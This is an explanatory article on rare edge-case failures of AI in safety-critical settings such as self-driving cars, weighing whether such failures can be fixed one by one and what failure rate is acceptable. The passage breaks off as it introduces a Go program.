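# Rare failures of AI in safety-critical use: can they be fixed one by one, and what failure rate is acceptable?

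## What an edge case is and what the dispute is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now drive taxis, help doctors read scans and trade on financial markets. They usually work, but when they fail, the cause is often an edge case, a situation that is rare in or missing from the developers' data. Where lives or large sums are at stake, whether anyone should rely on the system at all depends on these rare failures. Researchers and companies disagree about whether developers can fix them one at a time, and the answer affects how many failures the public should accept.

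Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, gives a good example in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. He compares two street scenes. In one, a pedestrian rests a hand on a stop sign's post, which is fixed in the ground. A car should stop, let the pedestrian cross, and drive on. In the other, a road worker is holding the post, and the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any good training dataset includes people, poles and stop signs. The key difference between the scenes is whether the post is fixed in the ground, and other clues are not always available. The worker is probably wearing high-visibility clothing, but the roadworks may be out of sight round a corner.

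An edge case is a situation that a system's training or design covered too thinly for the system to handle it reliably, whether or not people find it unusual. In this field, "rare" can mean that a situation seldom happens or that it seldom appears in the data. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) at the robotaxi company Waymo searched the logs of 6,391,012 miles of driving for difficult scenes such as debris on the road or vehicles cutting in. Automated filters kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers threw out about seven in ten of those, so the scenes that remained were rare even in life, at roughly 0.03% of the total. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) also presents a collection of "long-tail" scenes, but it includes night driving, which is common in life, because 88% of the scenes in a reference dataset come from daytime.

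### Four kinds of edge case

Some edge cases involve a rare object. Koopman has seen stop signs at naval air stations that tell drivers to yield to crossing jet fighters, and few training sets will contain one. Others fall between familiar conditions. If the data come from dry days and rainy days, a road that is still damp after rain belongs to neither group, and the software may treat it as fully dry or fully wet. Still others are extreme conditions, such as ice or a flood, that are so far outside the data that the software has nothing to extrapolate from.

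The stop-sign scenes belong to the remaining kind, a new combination of ordinary things. This kind is probably the hardest to deal with because there are so many possible combinations. A thousand familiar elements make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Most are harmless, and nobody can list in advance the ones that change how a car should behave. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. The crash looks like a case of this kind, since pedestrians, bicycles and darkness are all ordinary. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the perception software switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", which delayed the braking.

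### How a trained model can be confident and wrong

Developers train a model on examples, such as street photographs in which people have marked and named each object, instead of writing its rules by hand. A training procedure gradually changes the model's internal numbers until its answers are as close as possible to the marked ones. Engineers write a specification for each conventional part. For a learned part, as the National Academies explain, the examples are the specification, and it always has gaps because nobody can photograph every possible scene. Safety depends on the assumption that a scene between known examples will get an answer between theirs.

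Training also aims to keep the average error low. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, point out that standard methods give every example the same weight. A mistake on a scene that occurs once in a million examples therefore barely raises the average, however deadly it would be on the road. The model may also achieve a low average error by relying on irrelevant features. One system that distinguished bears from dogs turned out to rely on the snow in the background.

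Engineers call a situation out of distribution when it is unlike the data the system trained on. The difference can look small to a person. The National Academies describe racing drones that learned by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily outflew them.

Such errors would matter less if the software reliably flagged uncertain answers. Many classifiers convert their internal scores into percentages that add up to 100 across a fixed list of categories. If the list has no entry for a person on an electric scooter, the software must divide the 100 among "pedestrian", "car" and the other categories. Because a rider looks far more like a pedestrian than a car, "pedestrian" may get nearly all of it. Abrecht and colleagues warn that these percentages are not the probability that the answer is right.

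Researchers measure the mismatch between confidence and accuracy as calibration. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its stated confidence is 80%. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, had a mean confidence of 0.999 over 2,000 questions but got only 55.6% of them right. Part of this gap may be an artefact of computing confidence from very short answers. Still, on another dataset the same model put every answer in the same top band of confidence and got 91.1% right, so its confidence could not be used to tell which dataset it was doing badly on.

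Koopman writes that machine learning is over-confident on edge cases "by nature", which is probably too strong. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six image classifiers on a standard photograph collection and on 97 altered or harder versions of it. Confidence generally rose relative to accuracy on unfamiliar images, whatever the classifier's design. Older models went from overconfident to extremely overconfident. Three newer models were underconfident on familiar images, so the same shift left them roughly calibrated or slightly overconfident, and one stayed underconfident throughout. Rescaling the confidence scores after training, a common remedy, improved calibration on familiar images but could worsen it on severely altered ones.

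### Is every mistake an edge case?

Koopman defines an edge case as anything missing from the training data or under-represented in it. He points out that, by this definition, a self-driving car that makes a mistake has met an edge case, unless its equipment was defective.

Under this definition, an everyday situation can be an edge case if the system's training data did not cover it, so a company cannot excuse a failure by calling the situation unusual. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, such as raincoats, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

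As an account of why a particular failure happened, the definition does less well. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use traffic signs to separate several things that it runs together. Take a car built for the European market:

- A Chinese sign lies outside the car's operating domain, meaning the places, conditions and tasks for which the system has approval. (The driving standard SAE J3016 uses the term "operational design domain" and includes limits of weather, geography and time of day.)
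- A rare European sign lies inside the operating domain, but too few training images show it.
- Another European sign may appear in the data and the model still fails to learn it, because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

More data should help with the rare European sign. For the Chinese sign, the sensible remedy is to restrict the car to Europe. The unlearned sign fits Koopman's definition only if "under-trained" replaces "under-represented", and he switches from one term to the other. Some mistakes have little to do with which situations the training data covers. For example, a human annotator may have drawn a box in the wrong place, or the camera may have been unable to see around a corner.

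There is also a danger of circularity. If the only evidence that a scene was under-represented is that the car got it wrong, then "edge cases cause mistakes" tells an engineer nothing. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, escape this by defining the term (they prefer "corner case") from the data alone. Let D be the collected images with their labels, and P_D the distribution of that collection. A new image x with correct label y is a corner case if and only if

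P_D(x, y) ≈ 0

An edge case is an example for which the collection contains almost nothing similar with the same label. One method measures how far a new image lies from its nearest neighbours in the training data, so an engineer can run the check before anything goes wrong.

The drawback is that, under this definition, snow stops being a corner case once developers add snow scenes to the data, whether or not the car now drives well in snow. A pedestrian who jumps out from behind a parked car is not a corner case either if the data include such scenes, though the danger remains. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not cover risky but familiar situations like this, which require changes in driving behaviour.

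*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) argued that neural networks failed far more often than certified critical systems are allowed to, even on familiar inputs, and that their performance fell only gradually as inputs became less familiar. A system is more likely to fail on cases that its training data covers thinly, but thin coverage does not determine whether it will fail on a given case. A good record on familiar cases also does not prove that the system is safe on them.

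### Counting failures

A failure rate is the number of failures of a stated severity per unit of use, such as deaths per hundred million miles or missed tumours per thousand patients. Comparisons that leave out the unit or the severity can mislead. The National Academies compare the 97.0% accuracy of a leading image-recognition program with a common requirement for safety-critical systems, an error rate of one in a billion. The program's 3% error rate is thirty million times higher, and the Academies conclude that existing machine-learning methods cannot close the gap alone. But the 3% is a rate per photograph. With a camera that takes ten pictures a second, it would mean over a thousand misread pictures an hour. Few of these need cause a crash, because another picture arrives a tenth of a second later. The one-in-a-billion figure is a target for the whole system, and it needs a unit, such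 as an hour or a mile, before anyone can test it.

Severity matters because safety engineers usually calculate risk as exposure multiplied by severity. A grave event that almost never happens can therefore carry as much risk as a mild one that happens daily. Because "getting lucky doesn't scale," Koopman also counts a dangerous error as a safety failure even if it happens to hurt nobody.

Failures also differ in whether they are reproducible, meaning that they recur whenever the same kind of situation does. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of an unfamiliar road sign that orders drivers to stop. Because the developers never trained the network on similar signs, it has a weakness that this sign triggers. The network misidentifies the sign, and the car may fail to stop. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also means "stop", no harm follows. A chance error comes from something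 like momentary noise in a sensor, and the same scene a minute later might cause no trouble. Developers can trigger a reproducible failure again, study it and test a repair. They can only make chance errors less likely, by using better sensors or checking several sensors against one another.

The two can be hard to tell apart, because some failures that seem random are reproducible and have a trigger nobody has found yet. For example, glare that briefly blinds a camera looks like bad luck until someone notices that it happens at the same west-facing junction every clear evening.

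### The two positions

What might be called the repair view holds that failures share causes, so repairs accumulate. Through incremental tuning, developers find failures and remove them with new data, retraining, rules or limits on use, without changing the kind of system. The view assumes that most serious failures can be reproduced, and that many of them share a single cause, so that a repair also covers scenes nobody has tested. For example, one gap in the data might cause failures with both raincoats and construction vests. The view also assumes that repairs last and don't break something else, and that the residual risk, which remains after developers have dealt with every known failure, eventually becomes small enough to accept.

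Each premise has some support. Schmidt and colleagues write that adding specific samples can resolve corner cases, though this is partly true by their definition of a corner case. The National Academies call for an "outer loop" in which engineers detect novelties, collect data on them and retrain the system, but they present the loop as a permanent requirement and do not promise that novelties will stop appearing.

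Proponents of the novelty view argue that new kinds of situation never run out in practice, so only a system that can reason about them is adequate. This is partly because the world keeps changing. Electric scooters, for example, appeared on streets after developers had assembled many of their datasets. Proponents add that these situations, though each is very rare, together carry too much risk to ignore (statisticians call this a heavy tail), and that training on examples does not prepare a system for kinds it has never encountered. They say general intelligence does, in the limited sense of an ability to handle a new kind of situation by reasoning from broad knowledge.

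Koopman gives an everyday example of that ability. He once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and slowed down because something felt wrong. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash too thin for him to see. If he had driven between them, his car would have caught the leash.

One can accept that new situations will never stop arising and still doubt the conclusion, because a system could have broad knowledge and reason badly with it at a critical moment. The National Academies, describing the field at the end of 2024, found the versatility of very large general-purpose models promising for changing conditions, but judged that the models fell short of safety standards, citing false results and the difficulty of tracing an answer to its source. Newer models may do better, but a model that can handle more kinds of situation does not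 necessarily handle each of them reliably.

The main question is how much of the remaining risk each repair removes, compared with how much new risk arises as the world changes and the system is used in new places. Examples alone will not settle this, because someone on the repair view can correctly point to a failure that developers fixed, and someone on the novelty view can correctly point to one that nobody foresaw.

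Koopman accepts most of the novelty view of edge cases but rejects its "only". A car, like other systems, can have a fallback, meaning that it stops, refuses, or passes the case to a person instead of acting on its own judgement. A car whose cameras cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead can slow down and look again from closer. That helps only if the software detects the difficulty in time, and novelty detectors also miss some cases. The National Academies explain that a network learns to represent only the features its training task required, so it can mistake a new object for a familiar one when the two differ only in other features.

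Which of these is right affects what failure rate is acceptable. If repairs accumulate, a regulator might tolerate a higher rate today than it would accept permanently, provided the rate does fall. If they don't, the rate will stay close to what it was at launch, so it must be acceptable from the start. If safety depends on a fallback, the relevant rate is that of the machine and its human helpers together. This includes cases that should have gone to a person but didn't, and any harm caused by stopping.

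## Why many rare failures add up to a large risk

How much individual repairs reduce the overall failure rate depends largely on how many different things can go wrong. If two cars fail equally often when testing begins, but one has far more weaknesses than the other, fixing one of its weaknesses will prevent fewer failures on average.

### Koopman's two cases

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, illustrates this risk with two cars that each meet a dangerous surprise once per million miles on average. Each company tests its car for a billion miles, which he puts at about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

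The car with the short list has 100 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs about once per 100 million miles. In a billion miles of testing, the testers see each kind about ten times on average. The chance of missing any particular kind is about 1 in 22,000, so if the engineers fix everything the testers see, almost no risk from these surprises remains.

The long-list car has 100,000 kinds of surprise, and each turns up once per 100 billion miles. In a billion miles, the car again meets about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all are of different kinds, and together they cover only about 1% of the list. If the engineers fix every one, roughly 99,000 kinds remain and the car meets a surprise once per 1.01 million miles, about 1% less often than before.

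These calculations are optimistic because they assume that every repair works and that no new kinds of surprise appear. They also assume that all kinds are equally common, which is never true in practice. Suppose instead that half of a car's surprises come from 50 fairly common kinds and half from 50,000 very rare ones. Testing and repair would eliminate the common kinds and double the distance between surprises to about two million miles, but then progress would almost stop. Koopman calls this the heavy-tail ceiling. A company that measured only the early progress could easily expect it to continue.

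Koopman's arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show which kind of list a real car has. In 2018 he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide about the subject, and in a post that year, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he wrote only that such a distribution "could" defeat a process of driving, failing and fixing. By 2026 he was more confident. He now writes that the number of edge cases is infinite for practical purposes, and he doubts that anyone will solve the training problem in the foreseeable future.

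### How to tell which list a system has

The number of failures does not distinguish the two cars, because each has about 1,000 in a billion miles. The number of repeats does. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out the relevant estimate while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. If testers have recorded n surprises, and f₁ of them belong to kinds that have appeared exactly once, then

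chance that the next surprise is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

If we remove one surprise from the record, its kind will be missing from the rest only if it appeared once. The share of surprises whose kind appeared once therefore measures how often a recorded surprise is new compared with all the others, and the next surprise should be new about as often.

For the short-list car, the testers would expect almost no kind to appear exactly once among 1,000 surprises, so the estimate is close to zero. For the long-list car, they would expect about 990 of the 1,000 to be one-offs, so the estimate is 99%. They could tell the two cars apart well before a billion miles. After 40 surprises, or about 40 million miles, the short-list car would almost certainly have shown several repeats and the long-list car probably none.

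If engineers fix each kind of failure as soon as they see it, each kind appears only once in the record, whether the car's list is short or long. To tell which list the car has, they must either run the estimate on a version of the software that they leave unchanged or watch whether surprises become less frequent. With immediate repair, the short-list car would have about 63 surprises in its first 100 million miles and 23 in the next 100 million. The long-list car would have about 100 in each.

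In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to AI agents that write software. Using about 5,000 records of real coding sessions, they had a language model describe what went wrong in the failed sessions, then grouped similar descriptions into 538 kinds of failure. At the start, when every failure was new by definition, the chance that the next session would contain a new kind was about 0.15. By 3,000 sessions, it had fallen below 0.1. These agents look much more like the long-list car than the short-list car. The true list is probably longer still, because Li and colleagues drew their test sessions repeatedly from the same records, so they could not find kinds of failure absent from those records.

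Li and colleagues' main contribution is a version of the estimate that stays valid however often developers check it. Someone who checks an ordinary estimate every day and stops testing when it dips will sometimes stop when the estimate is too low by chance. Li and colleagues compute an upper limit that, with 95% probability, stays above the true chance of a new kind of failure throughout the test. This assumes that the test tasks resemble those the system will be given in use, or differ from them in a known way. The method also counts every failure equally, so a small chance of a new kind of failure is reassuring only if the unseen kinds are no more harmful than the seen ones.

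Any such estimate depends on how finely cases are divided into kinds. An engineer who treats "damp road at dusk" and "damp road at night" as different kinds will find that rare kinds make up a large share of almost any dataset. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows this effect in motion-sensor recordings of two people. The recordings fell into 14 kinds when sorted by activity alone. When they were also sorted by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, they fell into 78, and a larger share belonged to kinds with few examples. The paper also reports that about 95% of cases in a hospital database belonged to diagnoses with fewer than five examples, and presents this as a sign that thin coverage is a general property of machine learning. But the database held only 275 admissions, so a fine-grained list of diagnoses was bound to look thinly covered.

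### Why a learner gets so little from rare events

Koopman's calculations assume that engineers can fix a kind of surprise after seeing it once. Software that learns from examples may need to see it far more often. Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that this shortage of examples is the central difficulty, whatever the shape of the tail.

At each training step, the software takes a batch of examples, calculates how the model's internal numbers should change to improve its performance on each one (the gradient), and applies the average change. If one example in a million shows a safety-critical event and each batch has 1,000 examples, about 999 batches in every 1,000 contain no such event. Even if the changes from ordinary examples cancel out over time, they leave a random remainder in each batch, which obscures the rare event's small contribution to the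 average.

The problem is worse because a driving scene depends on many variables, including the weather, the road layout and the behaviour of everyone nearby. Liu and Feng (2022) explain in an earlier preprint that data become sparse very quickly as the number of variables grows. Two critical events may have little in common, so a company may not be able to combine what it learns from the few examples it has.

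Liu and Feng's theorem puts a figure on the noise. It compares the gradient estimated from all the data with one that counts only the critical examples and sets the rest to zero. Let ρ be the share of examples that are critical. Under two conditions,

variance using all examples ≥ (1/ρ) × variance using critical examples only

When ρ is one in a million, the ordinary data make the estimate at least a million times noisier. Liu and Feng call this growth exponential because they measure rarity by the number of zeros in "one in 1,000,000". Each added zero makes the event ten times rarer and the noise ratio only ten times larger.

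The argument's two conditions are more doubtful than its algebra. One is that ordinary examples contribute nothing on average. The other is that how much an example changes the model is unrelated to whether the example is critical, which Liu and Feng defend mainly for the start of training, when the model's parameters are still random. But at that stage a model learns a great deal from ordinary driving, so the two conditions are unlikely to hold together. Liu and Feng say that neither has to hold exactly, and it is probably still true that once a car drives well in ordinary traffic, training it on more ordinary traffic adds little. They also note that as a car gets safer, it has fewer critical events to learn from. Existing techniques for imbalanced data usually cope with fewer than a thousand ordinary examples for each critical one, while in driving the ratio often exceeds a million to one.

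The theorem also suggests a remedy, which is to train only on the critical moments. The University of Michigan (2023) reported that Liu's group had trained virtual vehicles on traffic data containing such moments, and that using these vehicles on test tracks could make testing thousands of times faster. Deciding which moments are critical is difficult. According to the 2022 preprint, the software must learn not only from crashes but also from near misses in which the car did the right thing.

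Liu and Feng's claim that the tail's shape is inessential is compatible with Koopman's argument because the two describe different steps. Liu and Feng's theorem explains why learning from a surprise is slow when surprises are rare. It gives the same answer for Koopman's two cars because their surprises are equally rare overall. Koopman's argument concerns how many different surprises there are, which determines whether testers will see most of them.

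### How much data would it take?

Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, have tried to put a number on the cost of relying on more data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, start from a pattern that researchers have observed in large models, in which error falls as a power of the amount of data T:

error ≈ T^(−α)

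Cutting the error by a factor of k then takes k^(1/α) times as much data. If α were 1, a 10,000-fold cut would take 10,000 times the data. For modern systems, α is estimated at 0.1 or less, and at 0.1 the same cut takes 10,000^10, or 10^40, times the data, which is more than anyone could collect.

Their companion post, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, tries to explain why α is so small. The argument has four steps:

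1. Take a rare kind of situation with probability p. In T training steps it appears about pT times, and each time it pushes the model in the right direction.
2. Common situations often have several correct responses, such as merging or waiting, but the data record only the one that the driver chose. The model therefore gets random pushes even when it has nothing left to learn from these situations. They accumulate like a random walk, in proportion to √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions in the input.
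3. The model learns the rare kind once the useful pushes outweigh the random ones, which requires T to be at least about 1/(d·p²). A situation ten times rarer needs a hundred times more data.
4. Suppose that the kinds follow a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common kind has a probability proportional to i^(−β). A smaller β means a heavier tail. Adding up all the kinds that are still too rare to have been learned gives the remaining error, and

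α = (β − 1) / (2β)

With β = 2, α is 0.25 and the 10,000-fold cut takes 10^16 times the data. With β = 1.25, α is 0.1 and the cut takes 10^40 times the data. Even with an extremely thin tail, α could not exceed one half, so the cut would take at least 10^8 times the data.

These figures depend heavily on β, but neither post measures its value for driving. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua show that a β of 1.25 reproduces the exponent they quote for language models, so their explanation is possible, but this is not evidence about traffic.

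The derivation also rests on an artificial example. The network has a single hidden layer, 90% of its data belong to one common type whose correct label is a coin toss, and every rare example has one fixed label. Here, a program that stored each rare example would need to see it only once. By the same reasoning, its α would be twice as large, and for β = 1.25 the required increase would be 10^20. So the ordinary training method accounts for part of the difficulty, and the post's term for the limits, "information-theoretic", is too strong. But the tail alone still requires the increase of 10^20, which is also unachievable.

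Training loss is also not a crash rate. In a system that imitates drivers, the loss measures how far the model's output is from what the recorded driver did, and a car that merges where the driver waited may be safe. A model can also have a low loss and still be dangerous, because rare scenes barely affect the average. In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's example, a model could have an excellent loss and still fail every time it meets a motorcyclist lying in the road. The 10^40 figure is therefore little help in estimating how many more miles would make a car ten times safer.

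Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua have a commercial interest in the conclusion. According to Mobileye's *Diagnosing the Long Tail*, the two posts accompanied the unveiling of the company's own tools for finding rare failures and training on them, an approach it calls scenario boosting. But they had already argued in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016) that training a driving system as one piece can take exponentially more examples than training it in separate, meaningful parts. They also accept that developers can work around the problem, for example by using simulation or searching fleet data for rare events. The formula is an argument against relying on more of the same data, not against learning from data in general.

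### Do rare failures share causes?

Koopman's long list and the Mobileye formula both assume that each rare failure is independent of the others and that fixing one does nothing for the rest. Koopman's calculations remove one kind of failure per repair. In Mobileye's artificial example, the correct labels of the rare cases can be chosen independently at random, so a model could not infer one from another and would have to learn them one by one.

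Real failures may well share causes. Suppose that the long-list car's 100,000 kinds of surprise come from 100 causes, each responsible for 1,000 kinds. Each cause then produces a surprise once per 100 million miles, so testers will see it about ten times in a billion miles. If they can repair the cause itself, the long-list car becomes equivalent to the short-list car. The table shows the cases in between, again assuming that every repair works.

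| Kinds removed by one repair | Separate causes | Causes found in a billion miles | Miles per surprise after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1% | 1.01 million |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10% | 1.1 million |
| 100 | 1,000 | 63% | 2.7 million |
| 1,000 | 100 | nearly all | 22 billion |

A repair greatly reduces the risk only if it fixes hundreds of kinds of failure, most of which nobody has seen. Fixing ten kinds at once barely helps, so the failures must be more than loosely related.

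In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's example of such a cause, a model might recognise people only when it detects a head, a torso and legs together. It would then miss people whose feet are hidden by a car bonnet, who wear loose draped clothing, or who are cut off by the edge of the picture. A tester could list these failures as dozens of separate edge cases, though they all have the same cause. But the example is a hypothesis of the sort their tool might propose, and their post does not report how many failures it explained or how many disappeared after retraining. Koopman's examples of raincoats and construction vests are similar, and he accepts in his 2018 post that generalising from observed events to whole classes of unusual situations will help. Neither these examples nor a longer list of good ones can show what share of all failures has a common cause.

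A company could get better evidence by counting the same failures in two ways. It could apply the Good-Turing estimate once to situations as a tester would describe them, and once using the stricter definition from Li and colleagues, who count a failure as new only if existing fixes would not have prevented it. If nearly every failure involved a new situation but few needed a new fix, the long tail of situations would come from a small number of causes. If both estimates stayed high, Koopman's ceiling would be real.

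The company would have to test whether a fix covers a new failure, because engineers may be tempted to decide afterwards that two failures had the same cause. Before making a repair, it could choose some kinds of failure to leave out of the retraining, then check whether the repaired system now handles them. It would also need to track whether unexpected failures become less frequent as repairs add up. The places and conditions would have to stay the same, because expanding to a new city brings new kinds of unexpected failure, which could hide progress.

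## Fixing failures one at a time

A repair may fix only the failure that prompted it or similar failures too, depending on how engineers make it. They usually start with a recording of one failure and have to work out what kind of failure it is.

### The repair loop

Suppose a test car brakes too late for someone crouching at the roadside to change a tyre. Engineers have to notice the failure before they can fix it. A crash is obvious, but they may not hear about a near miss unless the software or a passenger reports it. They can also look for failures in simulation, using a program that learns which events are most likely to make the car fail. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that such a search tends to keep finding the same types of failure, or ones that no car could have avoided. The search found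 a wider range of failures after they added knowledge about driving to it.

Next, the engineers need to find the cause. The car may recognise crouching people badly, or it may have missed dark clothes against a dark vehicle. If they blame the posture when the cause was the clothing, they will collect hundreds of clips of crouching people and retrain. The original failure will probably disappear because that clip is now in the training data, so the repair will look successful, but the car will still miss people in dark clothes who are standing up.

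They then gather similar scenes, but may gather too few. *SemanticPlan*, a test set from *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026), has over 50 types of unusual scene, such as a police officer directing traffic, and places each type in three to five street settings. This is reasonable for comparing driving systems but would be a weak check on a repair, because a car that still failed in 20% of settings would pass all five tests about a third of the time if the tests were independent (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

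Once they have the scenes, the engineers retrain the model or write a rule. Retraining changes the same internal numbers that the model uses for every other scene, so an old failure can come back. A rule doesn't change the model but may conflict with another rule. "Never cross a solid line" and "leave a wide gap when passing a cyclist" are both sensible, but a car may be unable to follow both when a cyclist is riding beside a solid line. Two hundred rules make 19,900 pairs, and engineers are unlikely to think through all of them.

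Before release, the engineers replay old failures and a sample of ordinary driving to check that nothing else broke. This catches common faults, but it will almost certainly miss a new fault that appears once in a million miles. Every car then gets the same software, including any new faults. Regulators may also be involved. Waymo has recalled its robotaxi software over how the cars behaved around school buses, and makers of medical software can ask US regulators to approve a plan for future changes.

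### Finding similar cases or making them

Companies with many cars on the road can search their recordings. Mobileye receives daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles. *From Failures to Fixes* (2025) describes an academic version of the search, in which a language model processes a driving system's test logs and identifies patterns of failure, such as bad lane merging in rain. Software then scores every scene in a library by how closely its description matches these patterns and retrieves the best matches for further training. The method depends on the descriptions, which may be almost identical for two scenes of bad merging in rain even if a smeared lens caused one failure and a misjudged gap caused the other.

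Recordings also contain only what has already happened. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes searching data from "knowledge-driven" methods, in which experts work out what could go wrong. In *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop* (2023), for example, safety engineers write a template such as "another car cuts in", and software fills in details such as the other car's position and aggressiveness to produce as many versions as the engineers want.

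The same paper states that most traffic infractions come from rare situations in "a handful of scenario families", a claim it takes from earlier work and does not test. If true, this would help anyone trying to repair failures in groups, but failures in one family can have different causes. When another vehicle cuts in, for example, a car can fail because it sees the vehicle late, mispredicts its path or brakes too gently, and each fault needs its own repair.

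Another method is to train an opponent that controls the surrounding traffic and earns rewards for causing trouble. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), the opponent found manoeuvres that were less likely than those an older method produced, but about as realistic by the paper's own measure. Some made the car stall at a junction without a collision, so a search for crashes alone would miss them.

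Simulated scenes have drawbacks. Rahmani and colleagues list the gap between simulation and reality among the field's main unsolved problems, since a car can learn to handle simulated rain and still do badly in real rain. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) adds that training on the hardest scenes may bias a car towards worst cases without showing which scenes improve its driving in general. For instance, a car trained mainly among reckless drivers might brake too readily in normal traffic.

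Rules can also be applied while the car is driving. *AutoAgent0* (2026) adds software that proposes a way out when the car gets into difficulty, and hand-written rules determine which proposals can reach the controls. The driving model is not retrained, so it keeps everything it has learned. But the rules depend on a correct description of the scene, so they would be little help if the car had not detected a crouching person.

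### Avoiding a failure without curing it

A company can also narrow the operating domain, for example by keeping its cars off certain roads or not driving them when it snows. This is often the fastest fix and sometimes the most reliable, because the cars no longer drive in the conditions where they failed.

Restricting the car's operating domain works best when the boundary is easy to check in advance, like a line on a map. But heavy rain can start mid-trip, and the car must then recognise that it has left its domain and find somewhere safe to stop. Some failures have no usable boundary. Failures involving crouching people, for example, can't be prevented by excluding certain streets, because people crouch on every kind of street.

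Narrowing the domain can also make a car look better than it is. Suppose that 10% of its miles are in heavy rain and that half of its serious failures happen there. If the company bans driving in heavy rain, the remaining 90% of miles contain 50% of the failures, so the failure rate per mile falls by 44%. The software has not improved, and the failures will return if the company lifts the ban. People who would have taken a robotaxi in the rain must travel another way, with risks that the company's figures leave out.

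### Scenario boosting

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose scenario boosting as a more systematic version of the loop. Ordinary training gives rare dangers almost no weight. Boosting, an older technique, repeatedly gives more weight to the examples the model gets wrong, and so aims at the worst single example. But that example may just be a mislabeled photograph, and training would then focus on teaching the model the wrong label.

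Scenario boosting looks for the worst kind of situation instead:

min_θ max_{s∈S} E_{(x,y)~G(s)} [ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) ]

In this formula, f_θ(x) is the answer that a model with internal numbers θ gives to a scene x. The correct answer is y, and the loss ℓ measures how wrong the model's answer is. G(s) supplies many variations of a named scenario s, such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic", and E is the average loss over them. The procedure picks the scenario in the set S with the largest average loss and adjusts θ to reduce that loss.

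Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model has a loss of 0.9 on nearly every picture of a fallen motorcyclist and a loss of 1 on one mislabelled picture of an empty road. Ordinary boosting would focus on the empty road. Scenario boosting would check the average loss on other pictures of empty roads, find it close to zero, and focus on the motorcyclist instead.

A software agent called Meteor searches millions of hours of driving video, which Mobileye has prepared with a description of about 120 words for each clip, scores for features such as rarity and visibility, and numerical codes that place similar scenes close together. When the model fails on a training example, Meteor proposes a cause in words, such as that the model needs to see a head, a torso and legs together to recognize a person. Meteor then writes database queries that should find more failures if the proposal is right,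 including "torso visible, no legs" and "draped clothing person". It ranks the results, chooses the most informative, and runs the model on them. If the loss is significantly worse than average, Meteor accepts the proposal and sends the scenes to be used for training. When there are too few real scenes, a second tool, Genario, generates photorealistic ones and varies the light, the weather and the position of obstacles.

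The acceptance test can pass even when Meteor hasn't found the cause, because most driving is easy and almost any difficult group of scenes will have a worse-than-average loss. For example, people whose feet are hidden by a car bonnet are also very close to the camera, and that closeness might be the real problem. A stricter test would compare pairs of scenes that differ only in the suspected feature, such as the same person at the same distance with and without visible feet. Genario could presumably produce such pairs.

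The formula scores a model by its worst scenario. This is a problem because no model can do well in some scenarios, such as dense fog. If the average loss in fog cannot go below 0.5, cutting the loss elsewhere from 0.4 to zero does not improve the score. The engineers would need to decide when to give up on a scenario, and the formula has no rule for this.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that the tail is huge but "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools", because one name can cover many scenes that look unrelated, so there should be far fewer names than scenes. They show scenarios that Meteor has found, including passengers spilling out of a bus and an aeroplane on the road.

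This is plausible, but a gallery cannot show that the list is nearly complete. Mobileye defines a reproducible error as a scenario that the agent can name, which leaves out any systematic failure that the agent can't describe. It also sets aside "black swans", which it describes as essentially unrepeatable combinations of rare conditions. The claim therefore covers only the events that are easier to list, and neither post estimates how much of the risk they account for. It would help to know how many scenarios Meteor has named and how often it still finds new ones. Mobileye has not published error rates from before and after a repair either, and there is no known independent test of scenario boosting.

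### Can a superhuman Go program be patched?

The clearest controlled test of fixing failures one at a time comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, learned mostly by playing against itself. Before each move, it explores some of the possible continuations, which a neural network suggests and judges. The number of "visits" measures how much it explores. At 64 visits a move, KataGo is already better than any human.

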